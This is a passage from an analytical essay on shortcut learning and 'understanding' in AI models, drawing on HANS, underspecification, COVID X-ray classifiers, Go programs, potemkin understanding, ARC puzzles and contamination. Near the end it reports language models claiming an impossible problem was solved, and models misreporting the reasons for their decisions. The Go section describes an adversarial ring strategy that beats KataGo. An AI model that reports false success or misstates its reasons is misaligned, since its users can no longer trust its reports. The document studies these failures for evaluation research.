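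A better way to find out which rule a model uses is to write questions for which the suspected rule and the right one give different answers, as Erlwanger did with Benny. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) did this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* with a test set called HANS. One suspected rule was to answer "yes, it follows" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise.

The premise "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor" but not "The doctor paid the actor". Both hypotheses use only words from the premise, so the word-overlap rule labels both as implied, which is correct only for the first. To label both correctly, a reader has to work out who paid whom.

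HANS contains 30,000 such examples, and a suspected rule gives the right answer for half of them. McCoy and colleagues tested four models that had scored well on MultiNLI, including BERT. The models were almost always right when the rule gave the right answer, but mostly scored below 10% when it didn't. A model that found the sentences confusing would guess and score about 50%, so a score close to zero suggests that the model is consistently applying a wrong rule.

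People make a different pattern of mistakes than these models do. Participants recruited online got 76% of a sample right, and three linguists averaged 97%. The online participants did about equally well whether or not the hypothesis followed, so their errors don't seem to come from the same rules.

The models' rule fit much of their training data. MultiNLI's training set has 2,158 examples in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise and the hypothesis follows, and 261 in which every word occurs but the hypothesis doesn't follow. About half of those 261 have a "not" or similar word in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis, so a model could handle that half by learning a separate rule about negation. A model that got all 261 wrong would lose less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy on the full training set of nearly 393,000 examples, a difference too small to notice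 in a test score.

But the data were not completely ambiguous, since they contained the exceptions and the people who wrote the sentences had clear instructions. BERT probably also had the grammatical knowledge it needed. Earlier work had found that it was good at matching verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the examples in MultiNLI did not clearly show how to apply this knowledge to inference. This explanation resembles the defence that a model's performance hides its competence, but here the researchers could test it.

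The researchers added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS to the training data, and most of the models then did very well on HANS. The models might have memorised the sentence patterns, so the researchers also left some patterns out of the added examples and tested on those. BERT handled new sentences beginning with adverbs like "certainly" and "probably", but scored 0% on passive sentences whose hypotheses do follow. It had seen only passive examples where the hypothesis doesn't follow, and had apparently learned a new shortcut, which was to treat every passive sentence that way.

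### Equal scores, different rules

The models in these experiments could have failed because of their design, their data or chance. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) describes an experiment that isolated the effect of chance by training 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI. All the copies started from the same pretrained network and saw the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final layer.

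On held-out MultiNLI examples, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two agreed on about 93% of the labels. On HANS they varied widely:

| HANS examples where the hypothesis does not follow | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped ("The doctor visited the lawyer", so "The lawyer visited the doctor") | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase ("The tourist by the manager saw the artists", so "The artists saw the manager") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
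| Passive ("The student was stopped by the doctor", so "The student stopped the doctor") | 0% | 1% | 4% |

A model could therefore score 84% on the test whether it ignored word order completely or took some account of it. This is the red-and-circle problem in a real model, and here the same training procedure can produce either result. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the copies fall into two groups, one using sentence structure and the other treating a sentence as little more than a bag of words. The two groups lie in separate basins, which means roughly that gradually changing a model's parameters to move it from one group to the other makes it worse along the way.

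Even the best copies had not mastered the task, since a score of 66% is only modestly better than guessing and no copy could handle the passives. The variation shows that chance affects how strongly a model relies on the shortcut, but none of the 100 runs produced a model that avoided it.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) looked for the same effect in other fields. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger one first trained on 300 million images. They then tested the copies on damaged versions of ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in unusual positions and places. The table gives the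 average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation among the copies in percentage points.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On some of the damaged images, the copies' scores differed more than ten times as much as on ordinary images, and a copy's score on ordinary images did very little to predict its score on the damaged ones. Two copies of BiT disagreed on 25% of the ObjectNet images, compared with 9% of ordinary images from the same categories. But the average score fell by much more than the copies differed from one another. Every copy of ResNet-50 did far worse on pixelated photographs, so chance can't explain most of the failure.

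The researchers found similar variation in medical models. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease did about equally well on photographs from the types of camera in the training data, but their performance varied more on a new type. Copies of a network that identifies skin conditions varied in accuracy on some skin types, though the researchers call that evidence exploratory.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a problem in which the wrong rule scores best on the data. One earlier network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things about a patient that the photograph didn't show, so a network that ignored the ink would have scored lower. On that dataset, the highest test score would be evidence that a network had not learned the intended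 rule. With an underspecified procedure, the intended rule can score as well as the shortcut, but no better.

### X-rays from two sources

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way to find out what such networks had learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020).

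Like the earlier groups, they got their X-rays of patients with and without COVID-19 from different places. The 408 positive images came from a public collection assembled from scientific papers and websites, and the more than 112,000 negative images came from a single American hospital. So a network could get every answer right by recognising where an image came from, without finding any sign of disease.

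The networks did very well on new images from these two sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from a region of Spain. The researchers then trained networks on the Spanish images, expecting fewer problems because the positive and negative cases came from the same region. Those networks also did well on images from their own source but poorly on images from the original two.

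A drop like this could have other causes. For example, the positive images from papers might have shown unusually clear cases, while many Spanish patients had positive laboratory tests but no visible signs in their lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The drop remained, and simpler networks did no better.

The researchers also found some of the clues the network used. X-rays carry small letters that mark the patient's left or right side, and hospitals print them in different styles. In the example they report, swapping these markers between a positive and a negative image raised the network's odds that the healthy patient had COVID-19 by a factor of about a million and lowered its odds for the infected patient by a factor of nearly 300. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving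 the patient's shoulders to the top of the image also raised the odds of COVID-19, because patients in the positive images tended to be positioned that way.

These swaps are the study's best evidence about what the network bases its answers on. They are interventions in Woodward's sense, changing something that has no bearing on whether the patient is ill, and the network's answer changes as a result. The drop in Spain shows that something in the network's rule doesn't carry over, and the swaps identify part of what that is.

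The networks could have relied on shortcuts and still scored well at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a network can recognise a patient's sex, or the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at hospitals it has never seen. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the original and new hospitals, a network could use sex as a clue at both. They conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from real signs of the disease. That goes a little beyond their evidence, because they showed that such clues were available at both hospitals but not how much the networks used each one. A separate analysis did pick up lung changes that radiologists look for, so the networks may also have learned something about the disease.

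This shortcut was not a fair reading of the task, since the labels were about COVID-19 and the researchers' purpose was obvious. But the network was given only two sets of labeled images, which differed in dozens of ways, including illness.

### Go programs that people can beat

In Go, two players place stones on a board and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mainly by playing against itself and normally beats the best professional players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This second program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although it was not good at Go in general.

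To win, the attacker first builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't respond until it is too late, and loses the whole ring.

People can learn this strategy. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, used it to beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each was examining 100,000 positions per move. He also won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on a popular Go server. The attack takes many moves. In one recorded game, the human player had set up the frame of the ring by move 41 and loosely surrounded it by move 133. By move 189 the program could no longer save the ring, but the player didn't capture it until move 237.

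This example avoids several difficulties with the panda, because every move is legal, the stones are in plain view, and the rules determine who has won. An earlier attack by the same researchers was easier to dismiss because it got KataGo to pass too soon, in positions that human players would have considered won for KataGo but that the formal scoring rules counted as lost. KataGo could be said to have followed a reasonable interpretation of Go in those positions, but no interpretation makes it sensible to lose a large group of stones by ignoring a threat.

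It is less clear what KataGo had learned instead. For HANS, researchers wrote down the wrong rule in advance and the models behaved as it predicted, whereas for KataGo they found only a kind of position it misjudges. A plausible explanation is that KataGo judges whether stones are safe by a method that works for the usual shapes but fails for rings, which seldom occur when it plays itself. One suspected cause was the use of convolutional networks, which pass information between neighbouring points and might count the same information twice around a ring.

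*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested that suspicion and several attempts at repair. A Go program built on a transformer, a different kind of network, was also vulnerable. KataGo's developer had added positions from the attacks to its training data, including some in February 2024 from two new attacking programs. The researchers then trained another attacker against the May 2024 version. This attacker used a larger, more oblong ring and won 56% of its games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

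The extra training helped, since 56% is well below the original attacker's win rate. But we would expect someone who understood why the first ring was in danger to see that a bigger one was too. KataGo seems more to have learned a list of dangerous shapes. On accounts such as Hills's, which require applying a reason to a similar new case, this is strong evidence that KataGo doesn't understand that part of the game. It is much weaker evidence against KataGo's understanding of Go as a whole, because KataGo plays millions of other positions better than any person. Freeborn's idea of understanding in pieces fits this case well.

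### Newer models and old shortcuts

Some of these shortcuts have become less common. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (2020), Lifu Tu and colleagues found that models with more extensive pretraining did better on HANS after the same training on MultiNLI. They did better because they learned more readily from the few training examples that contradict the shortcut. When the researchers removed such examples, much of the advantage disappeared.

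*Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (Chenglei Si and colleagues, 2022) then tested GPT-3, a much larger language model, using a handful of examples in its prompt and no training on MultiNLI. GPT-3's score on HANS was close to its score on MultiNLI, whereas models trained on MultiNLI did clearly worse on HANS. This suggests that the overlap rule came partly from training on MultiNLI. However, HANS has been public since 2019, so models trained on large amounts of web text may have seen its examples, which makes a good score from a recent model weaker evidence than it would have been in 2019.

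A well-known shortcut in image classifiers was to identify objects by texture instead of shape. In 2018 Geirhos and others made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People went by the shape about 96% of the time, while most classifiers went by the texture and answered "elephant". Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues reported in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) that a version of their very large classifier went by the shape 87% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% for most earlier models.

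Relying on texture, a supposed shortcut, may also be a fair reading of the task. ImageNet's labels don't specify whether a cat-shaped object with elephant skin is a cat, and ordinary photographs don't include such objects. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2025), Paul Gavrikov and colleagues tested models that accept both pictures and text. Changing only the wording of the question could raise the share of shape-based answers from 49% to 72%. The models could therefore use either kind of evidence, and their usual answer partly reflected how they interpreted the question.

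### Pictures that models do not need

Models that accept pictures can answer a question about a picture without using the picture, a shortcut that resembles answering from the hypothesis alone. Yu Gu and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), using medical questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each question has a picture and five possible answers, and usually a short description of the patient. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, got about 81% right with the pictures and 68% without them.

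This shows that most of the 81% is not evidence that GPT-5 can read medical images, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5 ignored the pictures when it had them. The description often contains useful evidence, and a good doctor could also rule out some of the answers from a patient's age and symptoms. So GPT-5 may have reached 68% through sound medical reasoning as well as guesswork and remembered questions.

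To separate these possibilities, the researchers selected 175 questions that require the picture to answer. Without it, GPT-5 still got about 38% right, nearly twice what guessing would give. They also replaced some pictures with ones that matched a different answer choice, leaving the text unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from about 83% to about 52%. A model that relied only on the text would have kept giving the old answers and got almost all of these questions wrong, so GPT-5 was using the pictures for many of its answers. But it often failed to choose the answer that matched the picture when that answer wasn't the familiar one.

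In *Mirage: The Illusion of Visual Understanding* (2026), Mohammad Asadi and colleagues asked leading models questions about pictures without supplying any. The models often described the missing pictures in detail, including signs of disease, and still scored high on both general and medical benchmarks. One model came first on a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays without seeing an X-ray. The models' scores fell markedly when the researchers told them there was no picture and asked them to guess.

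Altering a picture gives better evidence of what a model does with it than removing the picture, which shows only what the model can do without it. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), An Vo and colleagues altered familiar images, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a fifth leg to an animal, and asked leading models to count the stripes or legs, which takes no expert knowledge. The models counted correctly in the original pictures but averaged about 17% accuracy on the altered ones, where they mostly gave the usual number.

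A person who glances at the altered logo might also say "three" from habit, but she would get it right if asked to count carefully. The models improved only slightly when the researchers asked them to check their answers. Their correct answers about the original logo were therefore poor evidence that they could count stripes, since knowing the brand was enough.

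## Tests of whether language models can use the concepts they define

An image classifier can only choose which label on its list fits an input, but a language model can define a haiku, judge whether a poem is one, write another and correct a third. Researchers can therefore give language models Turing's oral examination and also Hills's test, which no classifier could pass because classifiers can't explain anything.

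People also draw broader conclusions from a language model's test scores than from an image classifier's. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* points out that when a network classifies X-rays well, we conclude only that it will do well on similar X-rays, and nobody credits it with understanding vision. But when a language model passes an economics exam, people tend to conclude that it understands economics, as they would with a student.

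### Keystones

Marina Mancoridis, Keyon Vafa, Bec Weeks and Sendhil Mullainathan wrote the paper in 2025 to work out when that conclusion is justified. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function $f:\mathcal{X}\to\{0,1\}$ that marks each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people might have, including mistaken ones.

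Nobody can question a student about every string in $\mathcal{X}$. A keystone is a smallest set of strings $S$ that makes this unnecessary, because for every $f$ in $\mathcal{F}_h$

$$f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{ for all } x\in S \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

Whether a short keystone exists depends on how people misunderstand the concept. Suppose everyone who misunderstands haikus thinks the middle line has eight syllables instead of seven. A single correct haiku is then a keystone, since anyone with that mistaken idea would reject it.

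$\mathcal{F}_l$ is the set of interpretations that language models might have. A model might accept every poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables as a haiku unless it mentions snow. It would pass the test on any haiku that didn't mention snow, but still be wrong about what a haiku is. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, and each string that such a model gets wrong a potemkin.

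They show that a keystone for people is also valid for models if $\mathcal{F}_l=\mathcal{F}_h$. In the abstract, they also say that exams are valid *only* if models misunderstand concepts as people do. That doesn't follow, because a model that expected nine syllables in the middle line would make a mistake that no person in the example makes, and the same question would still catch it. A keystone works for models as long as no mistaken interpretation in $\mathcal{F}_l$ agrees with $f^*$ on all of $S$. But teachers know a lot about how students go wrong, and nobody has a comparable list for models. Without one, the main reason we could have for trusting an exam written for people is that models make similar mistakes.

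The framework also doesn't account for slips. Someone who knows what a haiku is will sometimes miscount the syllables, and her answers will then differ from $f^*$. If every wrong answer after a correct definition counts as a potemkin, then people have potemkins too.

### A rhyme for "out"

The paper's opening example is about GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. When asked about the ABAB rhyming scheme, GPT-4o correctly explained that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The other lines end in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the missing word has to rhyme with "out". GPT-4o supplied "soft", but when the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it answered no.

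Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers. I think most readers would find it odd, but "soft" sounds a little like "frost" and "lost", so the model may have matched the wrong lines. A person who lost her place in the poem could make the same mistake.

 She would probably notice on reading it back, however, and a single example can't tell us whether GPT-4o would have too.

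### Seven models and 32 concepts

To find out how common such failures are, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They used each concept's definition as its keystone. The models gave correct definitions in 211 of 224 cases (94.2%).

The researchers then set three kinds of task on the concepts that a model had defined correctly:

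- **Classifying.** The model judged whether an example was a true instance of the concept. Economics students wrote the examples for game theory. For the biases, psychologists judged posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting.
- **Generating.** The model wrote an example under extra conditions, such as one about friendship that uses dialogue and includes the word "gravity".
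- **Editing.** The model changed an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance of the concept.

The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model gets wrong. Someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so the researchers doubled the error rate for classifying:

$$\text{potemkin rate} = 2\,(1-\text{accuracy})$$

A rate of 1 therefore means that the model did no better than chance. The overall rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The first means that about 27.5% of the classifications were wrong. The other two are ordinary error rates, because generating and editing have no obvious chance level. (One copy of the conference version gives 0.44 for classifying, but the seven models' rates in the same table average 0.55.)

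The results for two of the models, with the doubling undone, vary a great deal by subject:

| Model and subject | Classifying, wrong | Generating, wrong | Editing, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, literary techniques | 24% | 42% | 33% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, game theory | 21% | 22% | 31% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, psychological biases | 31% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, literary techniques | 20% | 42% | 58% |
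| DeepSeek-R1, game theory | 9% | 63% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1, psychological biases | 41% | 18% | 55% |

The generating figures rest on one answer per concept, so each comes from a dozen answers at most.

DeepSeek-R1 made the fewest classification errors in game theory, where the right answer can be calculated, and the most on the Reddit posts, where it depends on the majority opinion of three psychologists. Some of the apparent errors about biases may therefore be reasonable disagreements with the psychologists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors when writing examples of biases or editing posts, which suggests that it knows what the biases are.

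The generating tasks in game theory have clear right answers, but some require a lot of calculation, such as inventing a game in which a player's best strategy is to choose an action with an exact probability. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash failed all of these tasks, yet it misclassified only 18% of the game theory examples. A student who understands equilibria could also find it easier to recognise one than to construct one that meets given requirements.

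### Critics of the potemkin test

A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions without being able to use them. The physics students who could recite Newton's third law but still said that the truck pushes harder than the car are an example. The gap between defining and using a concept is therefore not unique to machines, and a correct definition does not guarantee understanding even in people.

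Mancoridis and colleagues had anticipated part of this. In a further analysis, they required a model to define the concept and classify several examples correctly, then checked whether it classified all ten further examples correctly. Requiring more correct answers at the start helped only modestly. But ten out of ten is a strict standard, since a model that is right 95% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would meet it only about 60% of the time.

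The post also objects that the paper has no human baseline. The researchers reply to a similar worry by giving examples of errors that people who understood the concept would not make. But they selected those examples to make that point, so we still don't know how often such people would make errors on the whole test. The post's author guesses that their error rate would be below 20% to 30%, which seems plausible for rhymes but less so for payoff tables.

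The third complaint is that doubling the error rate makes the results look worse than they are. The doubling does make them harder to read, but the paper discloses it. The post then overcorrects by halving all three rates, though the paper doubled only one. For example, GPT-4o's undoubled rate for generating literary examples was 0.25, or 3 failures in 12, and halving it would give 1.5 failures, which is not a possible count.

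### Models that reject their own examples

A model with a high potemkin rate might have a consistent but mistaken idea of a concept, as Benny had of decimals, or it might have no settled idea. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for five true and five false examples of each concept. In separate conversations, they showed each model its own examples and asked whether each was a true instance. They doubled the rate of disagreement, so a score of 1 again corresponds to chance.

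GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning it contradicted itself about 32% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as badly overall, and on game theory it was no more consistent than chance. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which are reasoning models trained to write out their working before they answer, scored 0.04 and 0.03.

This test needs no human labels, so it avoids the argument about Reddit posts. But it can't show that a model is right, because a model with a consistent misconception would score 0. A contradiction also doesn't show which of the two answers was wrong.

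The researchers also had models grade their own answers using MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects. When a model got a question right, it wrote five related questions, answered them and graded the answers. It also graded versions of the answers in which it had been told to include a subtle error. The overall potemkin rate was 0.62, which means about 31% of the grades were wrong. In one example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, but then marked the answer wrong.

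Mancoridis and colleagues call the rate of 0.62 a lower bound because the test misses cases where a model wrongly approves its own mistake. That holds only if every mismatch is a misunderstanding, since the rate would also rise if a model failed to spoil an answer when told to and then correctly graded it as right. This may partly explain why o3-mini had a rate of 0.66 on this test but was the most consistent model on the other.

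*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) attributes such gaps to the architecture of language models. It argues that models can explain principles they can't reliably carry out because explaining and executing run along separate, uncoordinated pathways, a condition it calls "computational split-brain syndrome". The difference between GPT-4o and o3-mini counts against the strongest form of this view, which is that the architecture makes such contradictions unavoidable. On one test, the model trained to work through its answers showed almost none of them.

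The newest models in the potemkin study date from January 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the whole study on 2026 models. Evidence about later models comes from tests with other designs.

### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

Erlwanger discovered Benny's misconceptions by asking for his rules. Researchers can also ask for a solver's rules on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of puzzles that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) suggests that ARC might be too hard to be useful for some research and supplies easier puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside".

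Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three reasoning models on all 480 test grids in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They asked each model to state its rule and produce the new grid. They then judged whether the rule used the intended idea, fitted the examples in some other way, or didn't fit them at all.

In one puzzle, Claude Sonnet 4 stated the intended rule, which was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. That rule fit all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, where the task was to pick out the middle colour, Claude got the right answer using a rule about how often each number occurred.

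The models did far better when they received the grids as tables of numbers than when they received pictures. These are the results with a medium amount of reasoning and access to the programming language Python:

| Model | Correct grids from numbers | Of those, with an unintended or wrong rule | Correct grids from pictures | Intended rule stated, from pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
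| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

People who saw the pictures produced 73% of the grids correctly, and about 7% of their correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. When o3 was given the grids as numbers, it slightly outscored people, but more of its correct answers relied on something other than the intended rule. With pictures, the scores instead understated how often the models found the intended rule. All three stated it more often than they produced the correct grid, partly because they had trouble working out the grid's size.

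The comparison with people has two weaknesses. First, about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids were too unclear to classify. If all of those rules were unintended, the human figure would rise from 7% to about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true figure could be well above 7%. Second, the people saw colours while the models saw numbers, and sorting shapes by colour number is much more natural with a table of numbers than with a picture. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given numbers might use the same shortcuts, but reply that they are disputing the inference from high scores on this number format to humanlike abstraction. Their evidence against that inference is good.

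A stated rule is useful evidence only if it has something to do with how the model got its answer. In over 90% of the cases the team examined, the model's grid matched its stated rule, whether or not the grid was right. This makes it unlikely that the rules were unrelated to the answers, though a model could still find an answer first and then describe it.

Outside these puzzles, stated reasons can be less reliable. *Evaluating LLM Understanding via Structured Tabular Decision Simulations* (Li, Xu and Li, 2025) tested nine models on decisions based on tables of facts in areas such as medicine and finance. It compared the facts each model claimed to rely on with the facts that actually affected its answers. Some models were accurate but misreported what drove their decisions, and only a few were both accurate and correct about their reasons. People also misreport their reasons. In an experiment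 that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers tended to choose the rightmost of several identical pairs of stockings, and said they chose it for its quality.

### Ten grids per puzzle

If a model has found the right rule, it should be able to apply it more than once. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the same 16 concepts and used it to make 1,600 puzzles, each with ten test grids. They tested newer models whose parameters are public. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

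If its successes had been scattered at random, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of the puzzles, so it probably had a reliable rule for quite a few of them. The other 77% are harder to interpret, because Mondorf and colleagues did not ask the models to state their rules. A model with the right rule that copied each grid correctly 95% of the time would still get at least one of the ten grids wrong in about 40% of puzzles. The researchers did check that the puzzles were fair, and for 69% of them at least one model solved all ten grids.

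They also trained a small network from scratch on the three worked examples of each puzzle, and it fully solved 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples of each, it fully solved 58%. Too many rules apparently fitted the three examples, as with the red circles and blue squares.

The language models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC puzzles and 31% on the new ones. The originals have been public since 2023, so the models may have seen them in training. The new puzzles could also be harder. The ones about counting, for example, require the answer to be drawn as coloured stripes over the grid, which is an unusual way to report a number.

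ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* applies a similar check to games. ARC Prize wrote down the right strategy for each of a set of unfamiliar grid games and compared it with the reasoning that the two models, both from 2026, produced while playing. Coding assistants did the first comparison, and a person checked the findings. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the analysis covered 160 games and found three recurring kinds of error, and both models scored below 1%. If a later model scored higher, somebody would still have to check its reasoning in the same way to find out whether it had learned the intended strategies.

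### Changing the problem

Another approach is to change something in a problem that a model can solve. Much of this work starts from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 of these problems into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. Someone who understands how to add up a child's toys can do it whatever the child's name is and however many toys there are. Most of the models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The strongest models' scores hardly changed, with GPT-4o getting about 95% right on both.

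Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) that chance would produce much of the variation. If a model gets 80% of such problems right on average, its score on a set of 100 has a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so scores between 72% and 88% would be unremarkable. They also noted that the new numbers tended to be larger than the old ones, so a model might set up the problems correctly and still do worse because the arithmetic was harder.

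Adding a remark that made no difference to the answer had a more striking effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell by as much as 65 percentage points for the weakest models, and by 17.5 for o1-preview, an early reasoning model.

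The difficulty of sums with large numbers can't explain this, and subtracting the small kiwis looks like the result of a rule such as "use every number in the question". Schoolchildren use that rule too. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told 97 pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Of these, 76 worked out an answer from the numbers. Pupils learn that every number in a school problem is there for a reason, and a model trained on school problems could learn the same thing. Freda Shi and colleagues found in 2023 that models did better on problems with irrelevant remarks when the prompt included an instruction to ignore irrelevant information. This suggests that some of the errors came from a mistaken assumption about what the questioner wanted.

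Later studies changed problems so that the old method stopped working. *MATH-Perturb* (2025), by Kaixuan Huang and colleagues, used two altered versions of each of 279 difficult competition problems. One version could be solved in the same way as the original, while the other looked similar but needed a different method. O1-mini's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points on the second version. The researchers found that models sometimes applied the familiar method without checking whether it still worked. The second version is also harder, so some of the drop would be expected of anyone.

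In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues changed the premises of familiar tasks. For instance, they asked GPT-4 to add in base nine, where the number after 8 is written 10, and it did much worse than in base ten. They also asked simple questions to check that the model had grasped the new premise. When it passed that check but still gave the base-ten answer, the error came from applying the premise rather than reading it. The comparison still isn't quite fair to the model, because people also add more slowly and less accurately in an unfamiliar base.

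The latest work tests whether models object to a problem that has no solution. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) tested models including Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, with and without a warning. Reporting a solution after noticing that none exists is worse in practice than failing to notice, since the final answer hides something the model had already found. The study is small, with 30 pairs of problems in its combined comparison. The people who coded the answers also applied two of the original categories unevenly, and the researchers merged them.

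### Test questions in the training data

Test examples must stay out of the training data. This is easy to ensure for a network trained on 60,000 labelled digits, but much harder for a language model trained on a large part of the web, where people post exam questions with their answers. Researchers call the presence of test items in training data "contamination".

Searching the training data for test questions and deleting them is not enough of a precaution, because a search for matching text misses reworded questions. In 2023, Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a fairly small model on reworded test questions, and it scored about as well as GPT-4 on those tests.

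Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data, but Yonatan Oren and colleagues (2023) found a way to test for contamination without it. Test questions are usually listed in an arbitrary order, so a model that wasn't trained on the file should not assign the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one. If it assigns the published order a higher probability than all of 999 random orders, the chance of that happening by accident is 1 in 1,000. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and it can't detect contamination if the training data contained the questions one at a time or in another order.

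The most direct check is to write new questions. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote about 1,200 new problems matched in difficulty to those in GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, and the drop tended to be larger for models that assigned higher probability to the original ones. The leading models showed little or no drop, so although they may have seen the original problems too, they evidently didn't need to remember them to do well.

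Contamination can inflate a score without fully explaining it. A model that has memorised some answers may also be able to work them out. The only way to find out is to give it questions it can't have seen.

### What would settle the case of the missing rhyme

GPT-4o's "soft" could have several causes, and different follow-up tests would bear on each.

GPT-4o's failure to rhyme could have been a slip. We could check by asking for the missing word many times in separate conversations. If GPT-4o gave a proper rhyme nine times out of ten, a majority vote over five attempts would be right about 99% of the time. If it consistently misunderstood the task, it would keep making the same kind of mistake, and voting wouldn't help. Beger and colleagues repeated some of their puzzles three times. The models' rules fell into the same class all three times for only about 55% of the puzzles, although the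 overall rates hardly changed. That is too much variation for an occasional slip, but it doesn't look like one wrong rule applied consistently either.

The error could have come from the form of the task. GPT-4o had to produce a word immediately, and it receives text as chunks of letters, not as sounds. To test this, we could let it list words that rhyme with "out" before choosing one. This changes how it reaches the answer without telling it which lines have to rhyme. If the error disappeared, we would have little reason to say that GPT-4o didn't understand the scheme.

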